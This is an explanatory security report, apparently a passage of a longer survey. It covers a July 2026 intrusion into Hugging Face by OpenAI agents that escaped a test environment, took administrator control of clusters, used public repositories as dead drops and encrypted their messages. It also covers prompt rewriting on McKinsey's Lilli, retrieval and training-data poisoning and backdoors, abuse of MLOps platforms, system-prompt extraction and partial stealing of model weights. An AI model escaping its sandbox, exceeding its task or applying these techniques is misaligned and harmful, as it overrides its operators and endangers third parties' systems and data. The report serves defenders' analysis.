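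The agents opened five customer datasets. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian) quotes an early version of the timeline, according to which these datasets held solutions to ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later version, according to which the datasets' names and files only "suggest a connection" to those challenges and solutions. The agents clearly found material that looked relevant, but it is less clear that they found the solutions.

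The only customer records the intruders read were operational data about search queries sent to the dataset server. The disclosure of 16 July also mentions a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services used. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that Hugging Face said nobody took any user data. The timeline's wording is more precise than that statement, since five of the datasets belonged to customers.

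The short list of customer content reflects the agents' goal more than the company's defences. By Saturday night, the agents had administrator rights over several clusters. A criminal with the same access might have searched for private models to steal or demanded a ransom.

The agents also passed some of what they took through public repositories on Hugging Face, which they used as dead drops, places to leave material for later collection. The security company HiddenLayer found two of these repositories during the intrusion. Its account, published as SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, lists 544 objects, of which HiddenLayer retrieved 510. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* gives the total as 547, also with 510 retrieved.

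The objects included the agents' tools, the output of their commands and stolen files with their contents largely intact. HiddenLayer copied them because it was monitoring the site, and others could have done the same. Any credential in those files was therefore at risk from people who had no part in the intrusion.

### How much of the work was discovery

The animated replay of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* covers 17,613 recovered actions in about 6,280 groups, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. Daily figures from noze also add up to 17,613.

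| Day in July 2026 | Actions | Share | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | 3,779 | 21% | Leaving the test environment and setting up communications |
| Friday 10 | 1,135 | 6% | Quiet reconnaissance, including searches about the agent itself |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 | 44% | Taking over nodes and entering the private network |
| Sunday 12 | 3,892 | 22% | Exploring the internal network and source control |
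| Monday 13 | 1,130 | 6% | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

The total includes actions outside Hugging Face, though it is often quoted as if it described that intrusion alone. The company says the agents were inside its infrastructure for about two and a half days, which would put their entry early on Saturday. About 12,700 actions (72%) date from Saturday onwards. On Thursday, the agents worked mostly on other people's systems.

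Friday was the only day spent mainly on reconnaissance, but the agents kept gathering information throughout the intrusion. Elastic's list of what they did after the first foothold includes asking Kubernetes what their current identity was allowed to do, asking AWS which identity a credential belonged to, testing the cluster's APIs and reading its stored secrets. They had to find out the same things about each new credential. Nobody made the AWS identity request in Entro's experiment with leaked keys, but these agents did, so its absence there is no guide to how an automated intruder will behave.

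The agents also tested permissions without using them. According to Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline and is quoted by Forlini, the agents made every destructive call to the cloud provider as a dry run. Carreira takes this as a sign that they were finding out what they could do rather than trying to break things.

The first part of that reading is better supported than the second. An AWS dry run reports whether the caller has permission for an action without carrying it out. The intruder of May 2024 got the same kind of information from Bedrock by asking for a reply of minus one token. A thief who wanted to learn what a key could do would also have used dry runs, so they are weak evidence of good intentions. The agents were also less restrained outside those calls, where they took control of nodes and started programs that were hard to stop.

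According to the timeline, most actions "went nowhere". An intruder still learns from a failed attempt that one route is closed, so in a broad sense most of the campaign was a search. MITRE's categories are narrower, and a failed attempt to run code or steal a password would fall under a tactic other than discovery. The daily totals don't separate these purposes, so they don't show exactly what share of the actions was discovery.

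### Checking for changes

Many developers run models they download from Hugging Face, so an intruder who altered its files could affect them too, for example through data poisoning. The disclosure of 16 July reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. noze describes several of the checks behind the later findings.

The company checked its source code for unauthorised commits (saved changes), branches (parallel versions of the code) and changes to the automated build steps, and found none. This is slightly odd, because the agents had opened a pull request, which normally needs a branch with at least one commit. Presumably the company means that no unauthorised change remained or entered the code it uses.

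Hugging Face also compared its published packages and container images with their expected digests. A digest is a short value computed from a file's contents, so altering the file changes the digest. This check detects a file swapped after publication, but not a malicious change made before the official build, as in LiteLLM's October release. Hugging Face therefore needed to review both the code and the finished files.

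The agents had read an internal database belonging to the dataset server, but the company found that they had written nothing to it. Network flow logs, which record how much data passes between machines, ruled out a bulk copy. They are less useful for detecting a small copy, which can look like ordinary traffic.

SANS reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images. The agents had left pieces of benchmark code on many machines, and investigators couldn't tell this code from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Rebuilding a machine removed either one, so investigators didn't have to identify it. Rob T. Lee, who wrote the SANS post, also helped write an initial post-mortem that the Hugging Face team reviewed.

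### Why the response lagged behind the alarm

Hugging Face was already using language models to separate real warnings from routine noise in its security records. According to the 16 July disclosure, correlating several signals exposed the compromise.

According to noze, several layers of Hugging Face's security produced signals during the attack, but nothing combined them while it was still going on. The alerts also didn't get the priority they should have had. SANS adds that the early searching appeared as separate low-confidence probes, each too minor to reach the threshold for attention. Taken together, a few thousand such probes from related machines would have been alarming, but a system that scores each one separately would not raise an alarm.

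The accounts are compatible. Software can connect the signals and produce a correct warning that still waits in a queue because it has the wrong priority. As one of its repairs, the company changed its alerting so that a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It probably specified any day because the agents did their most damaging work on a Saturday night. About 39 and a half hours passed between their use of the administrator credential and their last recorded action on Monday.

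ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports a talk in Helsinki by Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the company. He said the security team first saw a large number of simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy. The number of attempts and the unusual way they were made soon suggested that this was not an ordinary human attack.

### How Hugging Face read the action log

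Reconstructing more than 17,000 actions by hand was impractical, so the company gave the log to language models. It first used commercial models through their APIs. Forlini identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because the log was full of real attack commands and their safety rules couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

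Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. Running the model on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the log away from outside providers. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days. It recommends that defenders choose and test such a model before they need one, but says this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

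Much of the log was unreadable at first because the agents had split their messages into pieces, compressed them and scrambled them with a key. According to noze, a plain search found only 25% of the exposed secrets, and the investigators found the rest after they reproduced the key. A company that stopped after the plain search could have left three-quarters of the exposed credentials working.

Elastic lists encryption keys among the things the agents carelessly left behind. The record of this case is full partly because of the agents' mistakes, and a more careful intruder would have made the log much harder to read.

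The decoded messages are fairly reliable because a wrong key produces nonsense, but a model's interpretation of them is harder to verify. Hugging Face used its analysis to separate real damage from decoy activity, and SANS describes records that contain the agents' own commentary and invented material. An agent may write that it has copied a database when the copy failed. Hugging Face matched the agents' logs against the platform's own records, which helps catch such errors.

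Outside evidence is narrower. HiddenLayer's objects come directly from the agents and don't depend on Hugging Face's reconstruction, but they were uploaded to the two repositories over less than nine hours on 11 and 12 July, out of a campaign of about 108 hours. ITWeb's *The trillion-dollar AI bet needs a security strategy*, written by a security vendor, reports that researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site studying what the agents had done. They too needed a lot of help from AI tools, and concluded that nobody yet knows how to understand a large group of cooperating agents well.

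### What automation changed

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) calls the intrusion the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack. Hugging Face says no human directed the individual steps. The techniques were familiar, however. According to the timeline, the main weaknesses were unsafe processing of datasets, access to cloud metadata, overly broad permissions and long-lived credentials, and a capable human could have exploited them too.

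Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* makes the same argument and claims that no step would have stood out in a security test report from 2015. This slightly exaggerates, because Kubernetes had its first full release that year. But stealing credentials from a program's environment and looking for an account with too many permissions are certainly older than AI agents.

The agents weren't exceptionally fast either. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) puts the time from the first foothold to full control of nodes at 4 hours and 53 minutes. Counting back from 19:53 would put the foothold at about 15:00 on Saturday. The intruder of November 2025 gained administrator access in eight minutes, but started with working cloud keys, while the agents had to find theirs. A skilled person might have taken no longer than the agents.

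The larger difference is how many routes the agents could try. They averaged one recorded action every 11 seconds across all of Saturday. When a filter stopped them from using the dataset worker to reach the metadata service, they switched to reading the worker's local files, which the filter didn't cover. According to the timeline, they repeatedly returned to earlier leads and changed channels when the company blocked one.

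Suppose, as an invented example, that each route into a system has an independent one in 1,000 chance of working. Someone who tries 20 routes has about a 2% chance of getting in. Someone who tries 6,280, the number of groups in the log, has a 99.8% chance. Real routes aren't independent, and many of those groups weren't attempts to get in. But the calculation shows how a program that keeps trying can exploit a weakness that a busy human probably wouldn't.

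Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, argues that human attackers have limited time and attention, while agents lose little by abandoning failed attempts. He also cites another intrusion in which investigators estimated that AI had done two weeks of human work in less than ten hours. Such estimates depend heavily on how skilled the human team is assumed to be.

The agents also covered less ground than the number of actions suggests. Many worked in short-lived environments that started from scratch, so they had to rebuild their tools. They repeated actions that had already succeeded, either because several agents were working in parallel or because they had lost track of what they had done. HiddenLayer found dozens of separately named tool families and four systems for controlling compromised machines, more than one well-organised team would probably have needed.

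ETN reports that up to 700 agents took part. If there were 700, the recovered log averages only about 25 actions per agent. The log is incomplete, and some agents no doubt did far more than others, but the persistence came more from the group as a whole than from any single agent.

The thousands of failed attempts made the investigation harder by obscuring the route that worked, but they also made the intruders easier to notice. Elastic, which matches the intrusion to its own detection rules, lists signs that a program was choosing the commands: skilled commands followed by malformed ones, repeats within seconds, and routes no person would pick. A patient human who made 50 well-chosen requests over a month would have left far less for the defender to notice.

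Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, concludes that the best models without guardrails "will find an exploit if there is one to be found". One successful intrusion can't establish that, since it doesn't show how often such agents search a vulnerable system and find nothing. These agents also had unusual advantages, because OpenAI had turned off its production safety filters, reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks, and supplied the computing power. A criminal would need to arrange computing power and models with similarly weakened safeguards. Stolen model keys can provide the computing power, as they did for the agents that Amazon described in November.

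## Write access to prompts, documents and training data

Hugging Face had to check whether the agents had altered any of its models or datasets, because such a change can affect users long after an intruder has gone. An intruder can also change an assistant's behaviour without altering the model, because much of what an assistant does depends on text kept in ordinary databases and storage buckets. An intruder looking for data to steal may find that the same login can edit the data as well as read it.

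Changes to different kinds of text take effect at different times.

| What the intruder changes | When it takes effect | Whom it affects | How the owner can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | With the next conversation | Everyone who uses the assistant | Restore the earlier text |
| Documents for retrieval | When a question brings up the altered passage | People who ask about that subject | Correct the document and the index |
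| Training data | After the next training run | Everyone who uses the new model, or only people whose prompts contain a trigger | Clean the data and train again, or go back to an older model |

These timings are approximate. Some applications keep the system prompt in memory and won't read a new one until they restart. An altered file in a bucket reaches the assistant only after the retrieval system indexes the bucket again, but a change made directly in the vector store takes effect immediately. Altered training data may go unused for months, and the team may never train on it.

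Security researchers call it "data poisoning" when someone changes training data or retrieved documents to alter a model's behavior. Rewriting a system prompt has a similar result and takes less skill, since the intruder only has to write instructions in plain language.

### Lilli, McKinsey's chat assistant

In March 2026, CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* described a test of Lilli, an AI platform that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff. Lilli uses the firm's own research to answer questions and handles more than 500,000 prompts a month. CodeWall sells automated security testing. Its AI agent began the test on 28 February with no login or inside knowledge.

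The agent found public documentation for Lilli's API, which listed more than 200 endpoints (addresses that each accept one kind of request). Of these, 22 required no authentication. One of the 22 saved users' searches in Lilli's database and was vulnerable to SQL injection. Programs use SQL to give commands to many databases, and if a program pastes a user's text straight into a command, the user can write text that the database will carry out. Lilli's developers had guarded against this for the search terms, but not for the names of the fields sent with them. The database's error messages repeated those names, so the agent learned a little from each failure. After fifteen rounds, it was receiving live data.

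CodeWall reports that the agent could then reach 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts and records of 728,000 files. It also found 3.68 million passages from the documents Lilli searches. A missing permission check let it read individual employees' search histories. It also found 95 sets of system prompts and model settings, which set how Lilli should answer and what it should refuse.

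According to CodeWall, the flaw allowed writing to the database as well as reading it, and Lilli's prompts were stored there. An attacker could therefore have rewritten Lilli's instructions for the whole firm with a single request. CodeWall doesn't claim to have changed any of them.

McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms a vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. An investigation with an outside forensics company found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. The statement doesn't mention system prompts, staff messages or any of CodeWall's totals.

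| CodeWall's claim | Confirmation |
|---|---|
| Lilli had a serious vulnerability | McKinsey confirms a vulnerability |
| 22 endpoints required no authentication | None in McKinsey's statement; CodeWall says it checked that McKinsey had closed them |
| The agent could reach tens of millions of records | None |
| An attacker could have rewritten the system prompts | None, though outside analysts find it plausible |
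| A rewritten prompt would leave no trace in the logs | None, and one analyst disputes it |

The analyst Kiledjian (2026) points out in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* that CodeWall doesn't separate the data its agent could have reached from the data it read or copied. The totals probably describe what the agent could have reached. To read 46.5 million messages in two hours, it would have had to fetch about 6,500 a second through a search feature. A database can report the number of rows in a table without returning any of them. If so, CodeWall's and McKinsey's accounts could both be right.

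The same distinction applies to the files. FStech's *McKinsey working to fix flaws in AI system after hack*, relaying the Financial Times, mentions access to document names. According to ig.technology, McKinsey said the underlying files were stored separately and were never at risk, but the firm's published statement doesn't include this. CodeWall says the records included a download address for each file but doesn't say whether the agent opened any of the files.

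The claim about the prompts matters most, and CodeWall offers little support for it. Its report first lists the prompts among things the agent found "beyond the database", then puts them in the database. Even if they were there, a flaw in the feature that saves searches would let someone edit them only if the feature's database account had permission to change them. It may well have had that permission, since many applications use one powerful account for everything. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, accepts the general outline of the attack but notes that outsiders can't reconstruct it, because CodeWall didn't publish the requests.

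CodeWall's founder told The Stack that McKinsey staff had proofread and amended the account before publication. That would make the account more credible, but McKinsey's comment to The Stack doesn't mention it. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* notes that the test also served as an advertisement for CodeWall.

According to Kiledjian, a company can detect a changed prompt with database audit logs, saved versions of the configuration, or software that flags unusual activity. A company with none of these could easily miss the change, since the program files would be unchanged and the assistant would still answer fluently.

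### Planted passages in a retrieval store

An intruder who could edit the 3.68 million passages behind Lilli could influence its answers more narrowly. A false passage about steel tariffs would affect only people who ask about that topic, so fewer people would have a chance to notice it.

Most experiments assume an attacker who can add passages but can't edit existing ones. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) summarises the best-known attack of this kind, PoisonedRAG. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then writes a few passages. The search must rank these passages among the closest matches to the question, and their content must lead the model to the wrong answer. A simple way to get them ranked highly is to begin each one with the question itself. Five passages per question gave high success rates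 on several standard tests.

*Divide and Doubt* (2026) follows PoisonedRAG's set-up and uses two stores of Wikipedia passages, one with 2,681,468 passages and the other with 5,233,329. Five planted passages would make up about 0.0002% of the smaller store, but the share hardly matters because the model receives only what the search returns. If the system fetches five passages and the five planted ones rank highest, the model gets only planted passages.

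The size of the store does seem to matter in other conditions. The construction study cites a 2026 reproduction by J. Lin in which the attack grew weaker as the store went from tens of documents to more than a thousand. This seems at odds with the tests on millions of passages, possibly because a planted passage competes only with genuine passages about the same thing. Wikipedia may have two or three passages that answer a particular trivia question, while a company may have forty versions of its travel policy. If so, a large store on mixed subjects could be easier to poison than a small one on a single subject. The retrieval software may also have differed between the tests.

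Success rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers count success differently. *SilentRetrieval* (2026), which plants one document per question, reports one score for answers that contain the attacker's text and another for answers that a second model judges to endorse it. An answer that quotes the false claim in order to reject it counts as a success only on the first measure. The study also checks whether the wrong answer persists across three rewordings of the question, which is closer to how real users behave. *ToxicRAG* (2026) also allows one document per question, but its retrieval measure counts a hit when the search returns any planted document, even one written for another question. This can make retrieval look more successful than it was.

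In these experiments, the experimenters choose the questions. An outsider would have to guess what a company's staff will ask, unlike an intruder who has read the assistant's chat history. Some attacks don't require knowing the questions. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes one that searches for a single passage that the system will retrieve for many unrelated questions.

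An intruder with write access also doesn't need to outrank the genuine documents, and can instead delete them or change one figure in a passage that the search already returns. Defences that look for oddly worded additions would probably miss a single altered figure. Comparing the passage with the original document would reveal the change, unless the intruder had altered the original too.

### Stolen logins on training platforms

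Companies often manage training data and finished models on a machine learning operations (MLOps) platform, a single place to prepare data, train models and put them into service. In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson studied three of these platforms in January 2025: Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google's Vertex AI. They work for X-Force Red, an IBM team that companies hire to attack their systems, and they assumed the attacker already had a valid login.

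In the examples, the testers get a login by tricking a data scientist with a fake sign-in request, finding a key in a public code repository, or taking credentials from an engineer's workstation. They then check that the login works and list the projects, datasets and models it gives access to. On BigML, the testers copied a private dataset. On Vertex AI, they exported a model to a storage bucket they could read with the stolen login, then downloaded it. BigML's keys never expire, so a key in an old repository may still work years later.

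A longer whitepaper from the same project covers data poisoning on these platforms. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey, says the work shows that the platforms are "vulnerable" to attackers with valid credentials. This wording is misleading, because the platforms allowed actions that their users had permission to take. Data scientists need to add, change and download data to do their jobs, so a software patch can't remove the risk.

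Later in 2025, Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* extended the research to MLflow, an open-source experiment tracker and model registry, and to Amazon SageMaker. Hawkins and his colleagues had carried out these attacks for clients, which makes them better evidence about real companies than attacks on a laboratory copy would be. In one example, the tester found the MLflow password in plain text in a data scientist's notebook and used it to list the registered models and copy one.

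Hawkins gives the minimum permissions he needed on SageMaker:

| Action | Access to SageMaker | Access to storage buckets |
|---|---|---|
| List and copy models | Read only | Read only |
| Replace a model's files | Read only | Full |
| Run code on a notebook machine when it starts | Full | None listed |

In the second row, the registry records where each model's files are, but the files are stored in a bucket. An intruder who can write to the bucket but not the registry can still replace those files, and the next deployment will load the replacements under the old name and version. A company that restricts write access only to the registry could therefore misjudge its exposure, and needs to restrict the bucket as well.

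The original model files were in pickle, a Python format that can run commands when a program opens the file. Hawkins's replacement ran a command that gave the tester control of the machine serving the model. He calls this model poisoning, but it didn't involve training a model. It is a serious attack that works like a malicious email attachment, and it isn't evidence that an intruder can bias a model's predictions. His simplest version replaced the working model altogether, so its predictions would presumably have stopped and someone would have noticed.

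The attacks left records that a defender could use. When a model was copied on SageMaker, CloudTrail recorded one identity listing the models, then requesting a model's details, checking whether the bucket kept old versions, and reading a file. Replacing the model added a write to the same bucket. On Azure, the records showed reads of the model and its storage location, followed by a download and an upload. Hawkins and Thompson had pointed out in January that defenders had few public detection rules for such platforms, and Hawkins helped address this by publishing searches for these sequences.

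These records may be incomplete. CloudTrail doesn't log reads and writes of individual files in a bucket unless the owner turns that on, so many companies would see that someone listed the models but not that they copied or replaced them. MLflow needs extra logging options set when it starts. An honest data scientist who downloads a model, improves it and uploads the result produces much the same sequence, so a match is only a reason to ask that person what they were doing.

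### What 250 documents can do

An intruder who can alter training data still has to alter enough of it to affect the model. Researchers used to describe the necessary amount as a percentage, which suggested that the largest models were fairly safe. At 0.1%, for example, an attacker would have to poison 260 million tokens in a training set of 260 billion.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. The behaviour they chose was producing gibberish.

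Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data and trained models of four sizes from scratch. For some models they also halved or doubled the amount of clean data. They trained every combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

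The researchers tested each model by giving it 300 pieces of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and measuring the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and a rise of 50 was enough to make the output visibly worse. The rise was over 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The standard amount of training data in the experiment was 20 tokens per parameter.

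| Model size (parameters) | Training data (tokens) | Share from the 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

About one in 620,000 of the largest model's training tokens was poisoned. That share was less than a twentieth of the smallest model's, yet the attack worked on both. A likely reason is that the trigger is rare. If a phrase never occurs in the clean data, more clean data gives the model no examples that contradict the backdoor.

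Gibberish is of limited use to a criminal, except perhaps to make a service unreliable, so the researchers tried two other behaviours in smaller experiments. They continued training an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a small specialised dataset) so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests. In both cases, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For fine-tuning, this held when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

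The fine-tuning result is more relevant to most companies than the headline figure. Few organisations train a language model from scratch, but many fine-tune one on their own records, which are often stored in the kind of bucket intruders search.

The main experiment used models of up to 13 billion parameters and didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When the researchers kept training the language-switching model on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened. Anthropic also cautions that more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code, may be harder to plant.

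Later studies differ on whether backdoors survive further training, perhaps because they planted them at different stages. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers poisoned 90 of 4,500 examples of refusals (2%), and the trigger then worked more than 90% of the time. A further round of clean training, in which the model learned to prefer some answers to others, switched the backdoor off. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), however, backdoors planted at the start of training survived the entire clean process that later turned the models into agents for running commands. Those models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

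Anthropic argues that the small number of documents is of limited help to attackers, because their main difficulty is getting any chosen text into the training data. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. This argument applies to an outsider who posts pages and hopes that a developer collects them, but an intruder with write access to the training bucket can add chosen text directly, whether 250 documents or 25,000.

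Poisoning only a small number of documents helps such an intruder because they're hard to find. Suppose a model trains on 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a reviewer reads 100 at random. The chance of seeing a poisoned one is about 0.01%. If a company has only 10,000 fine-tuning examples and 250 are poisoned, the same reviewer has a 92% chance of seeing at least one. The reviewer may still not recognise it, because although a page of gibberish is easy to spot, an insurance claim with the wrong label looks like an ordinary mistake.

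### Whether criminals do this

Public records contain few confirmed cases of criminals breaking in and poisoning data. Strangers have added models to open Ollama servers, but none of the intrusions described so far includes a confirmed change to a victim's system prompts, retrieval documents or training data. The intruder in Microsoft's RAGFlow case controlled a platform full of documents and altered its code to collect provider keys. Hawkins and Thompson suggest that attackers are probably developing private tools for poisoning, but give no example of their use. They do cite more than 100 models on Hugging Face, but those model files contained malware meant to give an attacker remote access.

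A sceptic can reasonably conclude that poisoning happens mostly in laboratories, though the usual reply is that victims wouldn't notice it. Souly and colleagues point out that ordinary tests of a model can miss a backdoor because the tests don't contain the trigger. An altered passage may produce one bad answer a month, and the person who receives it will probably take it for an ordinary model error.

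The lack of public cases is weak evidence that poisoning never happens, because victims may not notice or report it. Suppose criminals had poisoned data at 100 companies, and each company had an independent 3% chance of finding out and publishing the fact. The chance of no public case would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. If each company's chance were 0.5%, it would be about 61%. Nobody knows the real rate. The lack of reports is still good evidence that poisoning is less common than cryptocurrency mining.

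Intruders' motives give some reason to doubt that they often poison data. A cryptocurrency miner or a stolen model key starts making money within hours, whereas poisoned data helps only an intruder who wants a model to give a particular wrong answer. Someone who wants an insurer's model to approve false claims would benefit, and a rival or a foreign government might too. Decoys are unlikely to record such attacks, because these attackers choose their victims and most decoys have no training run to poison.

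Poor visibility is more of a problem for training data than for prompts. A company that keeps old versions of its system prompts can compare them with the current ones in minutes. Checking retrieved passages against the original documents takes more effort. Training data often changes every day for legitimate reasons, and a company may not keep a copy of what each model learned from. Anthropic calls poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders because the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, and the defender can inspect both the data and the model afterwards. That advantage is smaller for a company that has overwritten the dataset, because it can inspect only the model.

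## Learning about a model, from its name to its parameters

An intruder who can overwrite a model's files in a storage bucket can usually also read them, and so copy the whole model. Someone who can only send requests to the inference endpoint has to infer the model's properties from its answers. The table compares these two kinds of access for five things an attacker may want, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to learn through an endpoint.

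| What the attacker wants | With access to the files or the registry | With only the inference endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Read the registry entry | Compare the answers with those of known models |
| Output categories | Read the configuration file | Send many inputs and collect the labels |
| System prompt | Read it in the application's code or database | Get the model to repeat it |
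| Fine-tuning data | Copy the dataset | Recover fragments that the model memorised |
| Weights (the model's parameters) | Copy the model file | Recover a small part, or train an imitation |

A model with seven billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes and takes about two minutes to copy over a one-gigabit connection. It normally comes with a short configuration file that gives its dimensions. Researchers have used hundreds of billions of tokens to estimate the same dimensions through an endpoint.

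But an intruder can only copy models that the victim stores. A company that calls Claude through Amazon Bedrock never has Claude's weights, so an intruder in its account can use the model, as any paying customer can, but can't copy it. The intruder may still find the company's system prompts, its fine-tuning data and any models the company runs itself.

### Identifying a model from its answers

Strangers who find open servers often try to identify the model with a few harmless questions. Researchers do this more systematically. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes white-box fingerprinting, which uses a model's weights or internal activity, from black-box fingerprinting, which uses only its answers to questions. Only black-box fingerprinting is of much use to an attacker, since someone who can read the weights can usually read the model's name too.

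*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test of 165 models that needs only one token from each answer. It compares how often each model gives each possible answer to the same question. When asked for a number from one to ten, for example, one model might output seven nearly every time while another splits its answers between three and seven. The test assigned models to the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

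It is easier to check whether an endpoint runs the model its owner advertises. With the full set of questions, the test accepted 7.3% of impostors and rejected 7.3% of genuine models. With about a hundred one-token queries, the error rate stayed below 11%. One endpoint, sold as a company's own flagship model, was indistinguishable from a version of Qwen, a family of models that anyone can download.

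A company that adapts an open model can't rely on the changes to hide the model's origin. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) could still tell light adaptations of the same base model apart, although this was harder when they reworded the text. An attacker who identifies the base model can download it and practise attacks on it.

### Getting a model to reveal its instructions

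In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that tries to extract system prompts through conversation. It chooses among 28 strategies, half of them single messages and half longer exchanges, and favours those that have worked on the same model. It had 20 attempts at each of 41 commercially available models, and the researchers report that it succeeded on all of them.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers didn't have the true prompts to compare. They counted an extraction as successful if different strategies produced similar text, but a model can invent similar instructions each time. Of the 41 models, 29 were open models or community versions of them, which normally have no system prompt when called through an API unless the caller supplies one. The agent may have had little or nothing to extract from these. The models also named the wrong developer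 in 26.8% of cases, so some of the text was probably invented.

The evidence from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is better. Claude Code disclosed its instructions when the researchers asked, then helped them extract the prompts of the specialised agents that work under it. They compared one extracted prompt with the original, which anyone could have read in the tool's published software package. The two scored 0.94 for similarity of meaning, where 1 would be a perfect match.

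Zheng and colleagues also tested defences on four models whose prompts they knew. An instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered the quality of the extraction by only 6.0%. Describing common types of attack in the prompt lowered it by 18.4%, which still left most of the content exposed. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector outside the model that catches direct requests in a single message but has trouble when an attacker adapts over several messages.

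System prompts are harder to extract from the agents that companies now build. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried an older attack on prompts ranging from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. The attack recovered less as the prompts grew longer and more structured, and it did worse when the service hid the model's reasoning and tool calls.

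The usual ways of scoring an extracted prompt can be badly misleading. In an example from Li and colleagues, the real prompt lets an agent read the user's calendar and summarise meetings. A supposed copy that tells the agent to refuse to do both scores 84 out of 100 on a common measure of shared wording, while a correct version in different words scores 27.

They propose a more useful measure called adversarial utility, which is the success rate of a later attack that uses the extracted prompt minus its success rate without the prompt. In an invented example, if an attack works 20% of the time without the prompt and 35% with it, the prompt's utility is 15 percentage points. On six agents, their extraction method improved this measure by an average of 30.5% over other extraction methods. That result doesn't show how much a stolen prompt helps compared with having none.

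*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes a way to recover a hidden prompt from the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens, without persuading the model to reveal it. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) found that a model's top scores for possible next tokens can also leak details of a user's image that are unrelated to the question asked about it. A company that logs these scores should therefore protect them as it would the images.

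Fine-tuning data is harder to obtain through an endpoint. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) treats it as a separate target from a model's abilities and prompts. A model may repeat memorised passages, but it may also invent a convincing customer record. An outsider often can't tell the two apart, whereas an intruder who can read the training bucket gets the real records.

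### Why output scores reveal a model's width

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, March 2024) showed that an ordinary customer could recover some of a commercial language model's weights accurately enough to check them. The researchers did this by studying the scores behind each word the model chose.

To pick the next token, a language model first condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, h. The length of this list is the model's hidden width. The last layer multiplies h by a fixed table of weights, W, to get a list of scores, z = Wh, with one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model then turns the scores into probabilities.

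A model with a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of five words would have two weights for each word. It would multiply a word's first weight by the first number in the hidden vector and the second weight by the second number, then add the results.

| Word | Weights | Prompt A, hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt B, hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt C, hidden vector (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
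| no | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| maybe | 1, 1 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| stop | 2, 1 | 7 | 4 | 15 |
| wait | 1, −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

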